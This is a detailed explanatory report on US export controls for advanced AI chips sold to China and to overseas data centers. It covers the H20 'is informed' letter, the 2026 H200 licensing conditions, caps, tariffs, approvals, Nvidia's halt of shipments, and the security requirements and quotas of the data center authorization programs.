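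BIS can require a company to get a license even when the published rules do not. Several provisions of the EAR let it do this by notifying the company individually that certain items need a license because of an unacceptable risk that they will go to a prohibited use. Exporters call this notice an "is informed" letter. It takes effect without a public rule or a comment period, and it binds only the company that receives it.

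Nvidia received one on April 9, 2025, about the H20, a chip it had designed for China to stay within the October 2023 limits. The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 2.9. Both figures are just below the 3A090.b thresholds, which are 2,400 for TPP and, for chips below that TPP, 3.2 for density.

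Nvidia described the letter in a securities filing a few days later. The company needed a license to send the H20, or any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth, to China and other D:5 countries, or to companies headquartered there. The government cited a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On April 14 it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments.

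The letter relied on features that the published thresholds did not cover. The H20 is slow at arithmetic but moves data to and from memory very quickly, which makes it good at running trained AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore had a sound technical reason to look beyond total processing performance (TPP), but no exporter could have found the new limit by reading the regulations. BIS presents the H20 restriction as one of its achievements of 2025, yet its list of that year's regulatory changes contains no rule imposing it.

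A letter lets BIS stop shipments of a particular chip at once, before customers can stockpile it, and write a general rule later. BIS did this in 2022, when it sent Nvidia a letter about the A100 and H100 in August and published the first chip controls in October. The drawback is that other companies may not know what BIS is restricting. Nvidia had to tell its shareholders about the H20 letter because so much money was at stake, but a private company could keep such a letter to itself. A competitor might then keep selling a similar chip until it received its own letter.

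## Getting a license to sell AI chips to China

Nine months after the H20 letter, BIS put a limit on memory speed into a public rule. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to sell certain chips to China and Macau case by case if the chip is below two performance limits and the seller makes nine certifications about the sale.

BIS approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026. Far fewer had gone into use in mainland China by November, when Nvidia stopped shipping them, mainly because the Chinese government held back most of the imports.

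### Which chips qualify

The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a chip's TPP to be below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" to be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth total includes memory both inside and outside the chip's package.

BIS names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The makers' published specifications confirm this, and show how far Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, is from qualifying:

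| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| MI325X | 20,918 | 6,000 | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

AMD lists the MI325X at 1,307.4 teraflops for dense 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 20,918, which is only 82 below the limit of 21,000, so BIS probably chose the limit to fit AMD's chip. The B200 performs about 4,500 teraflops at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 36,000, well over the limit. A seller can still apply to send B200s to China, but BIS will presume that it should refuse.

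The rule's summary also requires a chip to have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The regulation itself does not repeat this condition, which could matter for a new chip designed to stay below both limits. A company could not make such a chip only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because exports to China may not exceed half of the chip's US sales. But it might sell the chip in the United States for a year to build up an export allowance, then apply for a license. The summary would rule this out and the regulation might not, so the company would be wise to ask BIS first.

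### Why the chips have to pass through the United States

Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from other countries and for transfers within China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, as Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes, so chips for Chinese customers have to go through the United States first. This route lets an American laboratory test the chips. It also lets the US government collect a 25% tariff when they arrive, which Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes as the purpose of the route.

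The end user must also be in China or Macau. BIS presumes denial if a Chinese company wants H200s for its own data center in Malaysia, so Tencent, the Chinese internet company, has a better chance of getting them in Shenzhen than in Johor, Malaysia. This is odd for security, since American officials can probably inspect a building in Johor more easily. BIS does not explain the difference, but the rule does keep sales on a single route where officials can count, test and tax the chips. In Johor, Tencent would do better to rent, because BIS reviews exports of chips for that purpose case by case.

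### American sales and American supply

The applicant files its certifications with the application or promises to file them before export. If it does neither, BIS presumes denial. BIS says it will routinely check the certifications for accuracy.

The applicant first states how many of the chips it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It also gives the chip's specifications and explains any changes since launch, so a maker can't secretly speed up a model that BIS has already examined.

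The applicant must then certify, with supporting data, that there is enough supply in the United States. Exports to China may not delay existing or new orders from American customers for any of the applicant's advanced chips beyond normal lead times. It must also certify that the exports will not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

It is hard to promise that sales to China won't delay American orders when chips are scarce. On an earnings call two months before the rule, Nvidia said that cloud companies were sold out and listed memory and foundry capacity among the constraints, according to a summary by VectorShift. The H200 and Blackwell chips are made with closely related TSMC processes, so making new H200s for China could well compete with making Blackwells for Americans. The promise is easier to make for H200s that are already in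 a warehouse. The allowance for normal lead times also helps, because an American customer who would have waited nine months anyway has not been delayed.

MeriTalk reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants American and allied companies to get the best technology first, without having to compete with Chinese buyers. But the certification protects only orders for use in the United States, so it gives no priority over Chinese buyers to a German carmaker or to an American cloud company buying for its data center in Dublin.

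### The 50 percent cap

Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The American amount is counted from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the application.

Suppose American customers have received 1,000,000 H200s, with an aggregate TPP of 15,832,000,000. Half of that is 7,916,000,000, which at 15,832 per chip gives a cap of 500,000 H200s. If 350,000 have already gone to China, another 150,000 can go. If American customers then buy 100,000 more, the next applicant can count them, and the cap rises by 50,000. H200s sold in Europe don't raise the cap, nor do those an American company installs abroad.

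The regulation does not limit the count to the applicant's own exports. A server maker that wants to sell H200 systems to China would therefore need to know how many H200s everyone else has sent there, and would probably have to ask Nvidia.

In the preamble to the rule, BIS describes the cap in terms of units shipped, but the regulation uses aggregate TPP. Both methods give the same answer for a single chip that always runs at the same speed. They differ if BIS pools chips of different speeds. Imagine a company that has sold 100,000 fast chips (TPP 16,000) and 100,000 slow ones (TPP 4,000) in the United States and applies to export both:

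| Method | If it exports only fast chips | If it exports only slow chips |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled units | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Pooled TPP | 62,500 | 250,000 |

The choice between a unit cap and a total processing performance (TPP) cap also matters if a company sells a half-speed version of a chip to China and BIS treats both versions as one product. After 100,000 full-speed sales in the United States, a unit cap would allow 50,000 of the slower chips and a TPP cap would allow 100,000. However, the regulation identifies a product by its specifications, so BIS would probably treat the slower version as a separate chip with its own American sales, which might be zero. A regulation normally prevails over its preamble when the two conflict, so applicants should calculate in TPP and avoid counting the two versions together.

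BIS says the conditions are meant to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States. The cap helps with this because its base excludes the Blackwell and Rubin chips that American companies buy, so China is allowed much less than half of total American purchases. The H200 allowance will also stop growing as American customers move to newer chips. But half of American sales can still be a large number of chips. The 3.4 million chips that companies asked to send to China would have required American sales of 6.8 million, and a Chinese AI company cares more about having enough chips to train its next model than about how many the Americans have. Chips that China makes itself also don't count toward the cap.

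### Barred uses and the Pentagon's list

The applicant must confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the deal may be on the Entity List or under certain US sanctions. Military users and these listed or sanctioned parties may not use the chips remotely either.

Critics say BIS has approved sales to the kind of companies the certification should exclude. All four Chinese companies that the House committee highlighted, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). But that list is separate from the export rules, and the certification depends on the EAR's definition of a military end user, which covers armed forces, police and companies whose work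 is intended to support military uses. A company can be on the Pentagon's list without clearly meeting that definition. The Pentagon also added some buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, Inquisitr reports.

The approvals may have been lawful, but it is awkward for one department to license large chip sales to a company that another department accuses of military links.

Nvidia argues that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology. At a House hearing in January 2026, lawmakers and expert witnesses warned that more access to American chips could greatly help China's military ambitions, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Nvidia's argument is reasonable for weapons built around a foreign chip, but it is weaker for AI models, because an army can use a model for years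 without owning the chips it was trained on.

### Remote users and model weights

Much of the rule deals with customers who use the chips remotely. The applicant must get a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and pass it on to BIS. These checks are supposed to keep barred users from accessing the chips over a network.

The applicant must also list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, including companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. The list may be empty for a carmaker that will use the chips itself. It could be very long for Tencent's cloud business, because the regulation sets no minimum size. Even a Shanghai start-up that plans to rent one H200 for an afternoon seems to belong on the list. A data center in Japan can rent 757 H200s to the same start-up before section 744.24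 requires a license.

A cloud company's list will be out of date within days, but officials can still compare it with intelligence reports, and a false list voids the license. The certification sets no schedule for updating the list, so BIS would have to require updates in the license itself.

If the buyer or end user rents out computing power, the applicant must verify further limits on that company. Unless BIS agrees, the company may not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license application. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The company also may not give barred parties remote access, even indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities".

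Without these limits, a military institute might get the finished model instead of the chips. Read literally, though, the limits are very strict. Alibaba runs a cloud business and publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models for anyone to download. If it trained one of these models on licensed H200s, publishing the weights would seem to break the condition. A public chatbot would also be a problem, because Alibaba could hardly guarantee that no military researcher would ever use it. But the certification doesn't cover companies that don't rent out computing power, so such a company could train a model on the same chips and publish it.

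A violation would also be hard to prove. A model's weights do not normally show which chips trained it, and a company with both licensed H200s and Chinese chips could say it had used the Chinese ones. BIS would need the company's internal records or an informant.

### Physical security and laboratory testing

The applicant must describe the physical security at the buyer's site, but the January 2026 rule sets no minimum standard for it, unlike some of the data center programs that BIS runs for other countries. Guards and locks would help against thieves or a dishonest employee, but not much against an order from the Chinese government.

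The last certification concerns testing. Before export, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips in every shipment perform as the application describes and no better. It checks the TPP, the memory and interconnect bandwidth, and the amount of memory in the package. The laboratory:

- must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there
- may not be under the control of a company from Macau or a D:5 country
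- may have no financial stake in any party to the deal and no benefit from the export beyond its fee

The laboratory can choose a representative sample from each batch instead of testing every chip, and BIS does not specify the sample size. The exporter sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping the chips. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another.

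The regulation covers only performance, although BIS said in a press release, quoted by Nextgov, that the testing would verify "performance and security". A laboratory that follows the regulation would find out whether someone had relabeled a faster chip as an H200, but it would not have to look for security flaws or test whether the buyer could tamper with the chip.

Testing is the easiest condition to enforce because it happens in the United States before the chips leave. But critics worry mainly about who will use the H200s, and few worry that Nvidia will secretly ship something faster. To learn who the users will be, BIS relies mostly on what the Chinese buyer tells the American seller.

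### The 15 percent share and the 25 percent tariff

The US government has tried two ways of taking a share of the revenue from chip sales to China. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15% of the proceeds. At the end of that month, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said the government had not yet published a regulation to put the requirement into effect, according to Fortune (2025). A second Fortune (2025) article reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials were already presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell.

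The plan had serious legal problems. The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor tax on exported cargo under this clause, because the tax depended on the value of the cargo instead of the services the shipper used. A 15% share of revenue depends on value too. The Export Control Reform Act also forbids any fee for submitting, processing or considering a license application.

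The best defense of the payments is that the companies agreed to them, so they were part of a bargain and not a tax. This defense is weak if the companies could get a license only by agreeing. But the argument may never reach a court, because a company that wants to sell to China has little reason to sue the agency that decides its license applications.

For the H200, the government uses a tariff. ArcaMax reports that when President Trump said he would allow the sales, he wrote that 25% "will be paid to the United States of America". The government collects this as a duty on eligible chips when they enter the United States on their way to China. The president imposed the duty under a 1962 trade law that allows import restrictions on national security grounds.

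A tariff is easier to defend in court, because the Constitution bans taxes on exports but lets Congress authorize duties on imports. A challenger could argue that the duty is really a charge for exporting the chips, since they enter the country only because BIS will not consider the sale otherwise. Importers can often get duty refunded on goods they re-export, and the challenger's argument would be stronger if the government refused that refund for these chips. The fee ban in the Export Control Reform Act would be harder to apply to a tariff, since the importer pays it at the border whether or not BIS approves the license application.

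Neither payment makes a sale safer, because a shipment that would help the Chinese military would help it just as much after the payment. Supporters can say that the tariff makes computing power more expensive for Chinese companies and gives Americans some of the benefit. But it also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds, and the revenue seems too modest to justify that. The 25% duty would have raised at most about $600 million on the $2.4 billion of H200-generation products that Nvidia sold to China in its best quarter under the policy.

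### What happened to the H20

The US government began issuing licenses for Nvidia's H20 in July 2025, three months after it sent the letter that halted sales of the chip to China. A few of Nvidia's Chinese customers got licenses, but Nvidia recorded no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July.

Large orders did not come in the next quarter. H20 sales were about $50 million, according to VectorShift's summary, which attributes the shortfall to geopolitical problems and growing competition in China. That was less than a thousandth of Nvidia's total revenue of $57 billion, reported in Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). A 15% share of the H20 sales would have been about $7.5 million. After regaining permission, Nvidia recovered very little of what it had expected to lose when the government stopped H20 sales to China.

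### Who got H200 licenses

The approvals that Mast's committee released cover December 2025 through May 2026. They include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. Together, these four companies account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the approved chips.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee also says Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales, but the committee's announcement gives no details. The announcement also doesn't describe the conditions on individual licenses, so the nine certifications remain the best public guide to what BIS requires.

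BIS has approved companies that assemble servers as well as companies that will use them. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation of New Matrix, which BIS had approved to build H200 servers. The company was 17 months old, and its listed address in Beijing was an empty shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. Corporate records connect two of its main owners to companies linked to Wise Road, a private equity firm on the Entity List. The newspaper had earlier found an apparently unused office at another approved company, Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker also on the Entity List.

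This does not prove that either company diverted chips. An empty office can have an innocent explanation, and BIS says it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. But a visit to the address would have raised the question before approval, and BIS makes no such visit for most applications. If the ownership links are real, they also show the limits of certifying that no party is on the Entity List. A company that shares some owners with a listed company but has a different name can pass that check, at least while BIS's rule on affiliates remains suspended.

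Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals for China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, BIS gave these applications unusual treatment while many other exporters were waiting six months or more.

Reuters reported 10 approved buyers, including TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but people familiar with the approvals told the Times that about two dozen companies could buy or handle the chips. The Times's count may be higher largely because it includes assemblers. Its sources also said BYD could buy tens of thousands of chips, whereas the committee's figures show 4,000. BIS may have approved more chips after May, or the sources may have been wrong.

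### How Beijing limited deliveries

A US license allows a sale but does not oblige China to let the chips in. In July 2026, Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

By then Beijing was reportedly about to allow limited purchases. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought it wanted to ease a temporary shortage of computing power for training AI models while still aiming for self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Beijing decided on imports case by case, and most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). For most of the chips that meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity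 to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

In early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 in the preceding months. Ten thousand H200s have a TPP of about 158 million, which is 13 times the threshold for renting to Chinese companies from a data center abroad.

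The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If an H200 costs about $25,000, 600,000 would be worth $15 billion, but Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of sales to China for the quarter that ended on October 25. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, which is much more consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the stored chips as sold, or the two sources may have overestimated the stockpile. In either case, the number of chips that BIS has approved is a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies have gained.

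Beijing's restrictions weaken one argument on each side. Supporters say that selling American chips keeps Chinese companies dependent on them. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. But China can't become very dependent on chips that it mostly refuses to import. Opponents warned that China would receive huge numbers of chips, and Mast told the January hearing that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. Sales on that scale have not happened, though they might have if Beijing had allowed them, so the American conditions have not been tested at that volume.

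### Nvidia stops shipping

On November 17, 2026, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) notes that Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast. That omission alone proves little, because Nvidia's August forecast also assumed no data center computing revenue from China, and the company then earned $2.4 billion of it.

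Nvidia had commercial reasons to stop the sales. Beijing was refusing most of the imports, and the $2.4 billion was only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. The sales had also become a political problem. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes increased scrutiny of Nvidia's China business after Huang's departure. Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls the same day Kress made the announcement.

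The halt was a company's decision and did not change the January 2026 rule, although Technopolis News describes it as closing a loophole. AMD can still apply to sell the MI325X, and Nvidia can apply again for the H200.

Congress could write the license requirement into law. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill by Mast that would have the Commerce Department require licenses for certain chips, Roll Call (2026) reported. BIS already requires them, but it can change its own rules at any time, and a statute would be harder to undo. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill because it would limit the president's control over chip exports.

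The licenses already granted may outlast the halt, because a BIS license normally runs for four years. Unless BIS revokes Nvidia's licenses, the company could resume shipping if Beijing let the chips in.

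## Meeting the security requirements for a data center

A data center that buys from three suppliers in four phases could need a dozen individual licenses and might wait months for each. In October 2024, BIS opened validated end user status to data centers abroad as an alternative.

The Data Center Validated End User authorization program had existed for 103 days when the AI Diffusion Rule replaced it with a stricter version, which BIS never enforced. BIS doesn't appear to have announced any approvals under either version. The two rules are still the fullest public account of what American officials want from a data center abroad, and BIS has since added several of their requirements to the rules for ordinary licenses.

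### Who could apply, and what they had to disclose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had a validated end user program for companies in China and India, which dated from 2007 and covered goods such as chipmaking equipment. In the October 2024 rule, BIS extended the idea to data centers in any destination where covered chips needed a license, except D:5 countries. The approval could include any controlled item the data center needed, such as networking or encryption equipment, except those BIS controlled as military items or for missile-technology or crime-control reasons.

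The data center could apply itself, or a supplier could apply on its behalf. Besides its ownership, its dealings with governments and armed forces, and the items it wanted, the applicant had to give BIS:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless a law or other exceptional circumstance prevented it
- any business with companies on the Entity List or the separate list of military end users
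- the physical and computer security at each site, and the rules for staff access
- a plan showing how much computing power each intended use required
- a map of the network and the companies that serviced it
- a plan for keeping Chinese equipment and vendors out

The plan for computing power helps show whether the applicant's stated use for the chips is plausible. For example, a company that asks for 10,000 H200s to run a hotel-booking chatbot would need to explain why it needs so many.

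BIS told interested companies that their national government would also need to assure the Commerce and State Departments that the technology would be used safely and securely. The agencies considered how well the country enforced its own export controls, too. A well-run data center in Riyadh could therefore fail to qualify because of the Saudi government's actions or its refusal to give assurances.

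If the reviewing agencies agreed, BIS would send a letter listing the permitted items and the conditions. BIS's examples of conditions included inspections by US officials and a ban on supplying computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to countries of concern. A refusal did not create a new license requirement, and the company could still buy chips under individual licenses.

BIS expected only ten applications.

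### What the approval allowed

Before the first shipment, the supplier had to get the data center to certify in writing that it would follow the program's rules. The supplier also had to tell the data center which goods it was sending under the authorization, so that nobody could later claim not to know which machines were subject to conditions.

The approval covered exports and reexports but generally not transfers within a country. If the cloud company in Johor that wants 64 H200 servers had this status, a supplier could ship them from Taiwan without a license, but a distributor could not use the authorization to deliver the same servers from a warehouse in Johor. The company could move its own servers between its approved sites, but it would need separate permission to sell them to another local company or send them to another country.

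The data center had to report to BIS twice a year, by July 15 and January 15. Each report covered the chips in stock, when they arrived and who received them, how the data center was using its computing power, and what each customer used. BIS could inspect the records on site. Companies that reexported chips to the data center filed separate reports every six months on quantities, values and destinations.

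The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated everything in the application as a continuing promise. If a new shareholder bought 30% of the company, the company had to report the change promptly, even if its application was still pending. BIS could revise, suspend or revoke the status at any time, in whole or in part.

BIS has revoked authorizations under the older validated end-user program. Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an had been on the approved list since 2013, and the October 2024 rule reprinted its entry, which covered nearly everything it needed to make flash memory. Less than a year later, BIS issued its *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China*, which removed plants belonging to Samsung, SK hynix and Intel. The removals took effect at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier. BIS called the arrangement a loophole and made no public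 finding that the plants had misused it, so they lost their status because policy had changed. A company planning a data center with a ten-year life would have to allow for the risk that a policy change could end its authorization too.

### Guarding the building and the network

The October 2024 rule set few fixed security standards. Applicants described their security arrangements, the agencies judged whether they were good enough, and BIS could make those arrangements conditions of approval. Applicants therefore had to decide what evidence would persuade the agencies.

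Physical security is meant to stop people from removing chips or tampering with them. An eight-chip H200 server contains about $200,000 worth of chips and weighs well over 100 kilograms, so a thief would need a vehicle and probably help from inside. BIS mentioned round-the-clock monitoring and monitoring by an outside company. An applicant could show its camera coverage, its alarm contract and several months of entry logs. An inspector could learn more by picking a few names from the logs and asking why those people were there.

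Computer and network security has to stop intruders who never enter the building. They might copy a customer's AI model, or use a stolen account to run their own work on the chips. BIS asked for a cybersecurity plan, a plan for logging and monitoring, and a procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents. A cloud company also had to explain how it set up customer accounts and controlled who could log in. In the preamble, BIS expected the cybersecurity plan to cover compliance with relevant standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, but the regulation's list of required information describes it only as a "cybersecurity plan".

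A security plan is weak evidence that a data center is secure, since any competent consultant can write one. A report from an outside firm that tried to break in, and proof that the company fixed the weaknesses the firm found, would be better evidence. The time the company's staff took to notice the test attack would be even more informative.

### Staff and suppliers

An administrator with the right password can bypass most technical defenses, and a foreign intelligence service can bribe or threaten that administrator. BIS therefore asked for a personnel security plan and the procedures governing employees' access. To show compliance, a company could produce its screening records, a short list of people with full administrative rights, and logs showing that former employees lost access on the day they left. It could also require two people to approve any sensitive change.

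BIS's sample conditions barred people who worked for listed companies or for entities or countries of concern. They did not bar people for Chinese citizenship alone, so an approved company in Riyadh could apparently employ a Chinese engineer unless its own letter prohibited it. Screening would also be uneven, because employers in some countries may be able to obtain police and credit records that employers in others can't legally see.

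The instructions to applicants were much stricter about suppliers than the preamble. In them, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a plan to keep "PRC-origin equipment" (equipment from the People's Republic of China) out of the data center and Chinese vendors out of the supply chain. The preamble refers only to prohibited technology and prohibited vendors, a far smaller category.

A compromised network switch could copy traffic to an outsider, and software that controls the cooling system could shut down the site. But a data center also contains cables, fans, batteries, transformers and the optical modules that link servers together, and China makes a large share of the world's supply of many of these. Taken literally, the instruction covers a Chinese-made fan as well as a Chinese-made router. An applicant could document compliance with an inventory showing the origin of each piece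 of equipment, but it would have to decide whether to trace components too, since a fan assembled in Vietnam might have a Chinese motor. It would make sense to concentrate on equipment that runs software or carries data, and to ask BIS to confirm that narrower scope in the approval letter.

### Customers and chips

Customer screening addresses the remote access problem, since an operator can keep every chip in its rack and still let a Chinese military supplier use 500 of them. The operator could show BIS its records of who owns each large customer and which customers it turned away. If it has never refused anyone, its screening may be weak, though its customers could also be unusually low-risk.

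The chip inventory is meant to detect diversion. The best evidence that no chips have been diverted is a list of serial numbers that matches both the manufacturer's shipping records and the machines in the racks. An inspector can also use the electricity bill as a rough check. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them at full load need 7 megawatts before cooling. If the operator reports that its chips are nearly always busy but the whole building draws 3 megawatts, some of the chips are probably missing or the report is wrong. Low power use alone is weaker evidence, because the chips may be idle.

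Because the data center reports only every six months, BIS might not hear from it about a server delivered on January 2 until the report due on July 15, 194 days later. With an individual license, BIS would at least have reviewed the order before shipment. Unannounced inspections would reduce the risk, as would technology that reports a chip's location, which BIS did not require in the October 2024 rule.

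### Protecting model weights

Model weights are much harder to guard than the chips. Copying them leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice, and nobody can recall the copy.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is one terabyte and fits on a drive that a visitor could carry in a pocket. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, an intruder could send the whole file out in about 13 minutes:

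8,000 gigabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 800 seconds

If the operator physically limited the outgoing connection to 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take about 93 days, which would give the operator a fair chance to notice it. The limit would also make the machine useless for many purposes, so the operator would need to separate the computers that hold the weights from those that do other work. Such a limit is more practical for a chatbot than for a video service, because text answers need very little bandwidth.

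An operator could show that it protects model weights by encrypting them in storage, letting only a few people handle them, and monitoring or limiting outgoing data. The October 2024 rule did not list these measures separately. They would have come under the general requirement for computer security, which left the agencies to decide how much protection a particular site needed.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's two kinds of approval

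BIS made the program larger and more prescriptive in January 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule divided it into universal and national authorizations, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the company that owned the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, that company also needed approval.

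Universal status was for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners, such as Germany, Japan and Taiwan. One approval would let such a company build data centers almost anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice of each new site. National status was open to companies from anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and it limited how much computing power a company could install in each country.

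Applicants for either status had to certify that they would meet the long list of requirements in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. They needed a record of running large data centers securely, complying with US export law and respecting human rights, or a credible plan to do so. The company, its parents, its subsidiaries and their personnel in their professional roles could not have ties to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies. Under the October 2024 program, applicants only had to disclose such ties.

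For computer security, the supplement used the benchmark of FedRAMP High, the standard for cloud services that hold the US government's most sensitive unclassified data. FedRAMP High has more than 400 controls, based on a NIST catalogue, including rules on passwords, visitor logs and backup power. JD Supra's summary of the rule describes three paragraphs of the supplement as baseline security obligations. These were due to apply only from January 15, 2026, which gave companies a year to prepare.

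BIS also created a new classification for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. It wanted companies to store these weights abroad only under strict security conditions, and to build the largest chip clusters in countries with a low risk of diversion or misuse. It addressed both weights and chips because an adversary that steals a trained model does not need to acquire the chips to train it.

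### Quotas for companies and countries

A company with universal status could install no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7% in any one country outside that group. An American company also had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security calculated these shares by adding up the TPP of everything the company and its affiliates owned.

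Take an American cloud company with the equivalent of 1,000,000 H200s:

| Where the chips are | Largest share allowed | Largest number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the United States | 50% | 500,000 |
| Outside the United States and the 18 partners | 25% | 250,000 |
| In any one country outside that group, such as Malaysia | 7% | 70,000 |

If the company wanted 120,000 H200s in Malaysia, it would need at least 1,714,286 in total, because 120,000 ÷ 0.07 = 1,714,285.7. To use its whole allowance of 250,000, it would have to spread the chips over at least four countries, since three countries at 7% each make only 21%. If it retired 200,000 old chips in Virginia without replacing them, its limit in Malaysia would fall from 70,000 to 56,000.

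National status used fixed amounts, which rose each quarter until 2027. All the published amounts are exact multiples of 15,825, which is almost the same as the TPP of an H100 or H200, so BIS apparently started from round numbers of chips:

| Period | Limit per company in each country (TPP) | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
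| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The limits applied to the total number of chips installed, so a company with 100,000 chips at the end of 2025 could add 170,000 by the end of 2026. BIS meant the limits to keep each company's clusters about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size needed to train the most advanced models.

Oddly, under the two methods, a Malaysian company with national status could have had 270,000 H200s in Malaysia at the end of 2026, while the American company in the example could have had only 70,000. The American company would need nearly 3.9 million H200s worldwide before its 7% share reached 270,000. BIS also let companies from the United States and the 18 partners seek national status, with certain limitations, which might have been the better choice for a single huge site.

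Buyers that had neither status and needed ordinary licenses shared a national quota. For each country outside the favored group, except Macau and the D:5 countries, BIS allowed a total of 790,000,000 TPP from 2025 to 2027, equal to 49,898 H200s. Chips for companies with national status did not count toward the quota, and BIS could up to double it if the country's government gave security assurances. Each license application needed a purchase order or similar firm contract, presumably to prevent companies from claiming quota for chips they might never buy.

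A separate exception let each buyer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, or 1,699 H200s, without a license. It excluded sales through distributors, so many small customers would have had to find a manufacturer willing to sell to them directly.

The quotas would have covered fewer chips with each faster generation. A country's three-year quota of 790,000,000 TPP would have covered only 5,642 to 7,900 Rubin chips, according to estimates of the chip's speed based on Nvidia's figures. One system of 576 Rubin chips would have used 7% to 10% of that quota.

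### Why BIS never enforced it

Companies did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until May 15, 2025. Pillsbury reports that on May 13 the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS objected to the burden on industry and the diplomatic harm of treating many partners as "second-tier". In practice, companies therefore never had to follow the quotas, the shares or the stricter security list.

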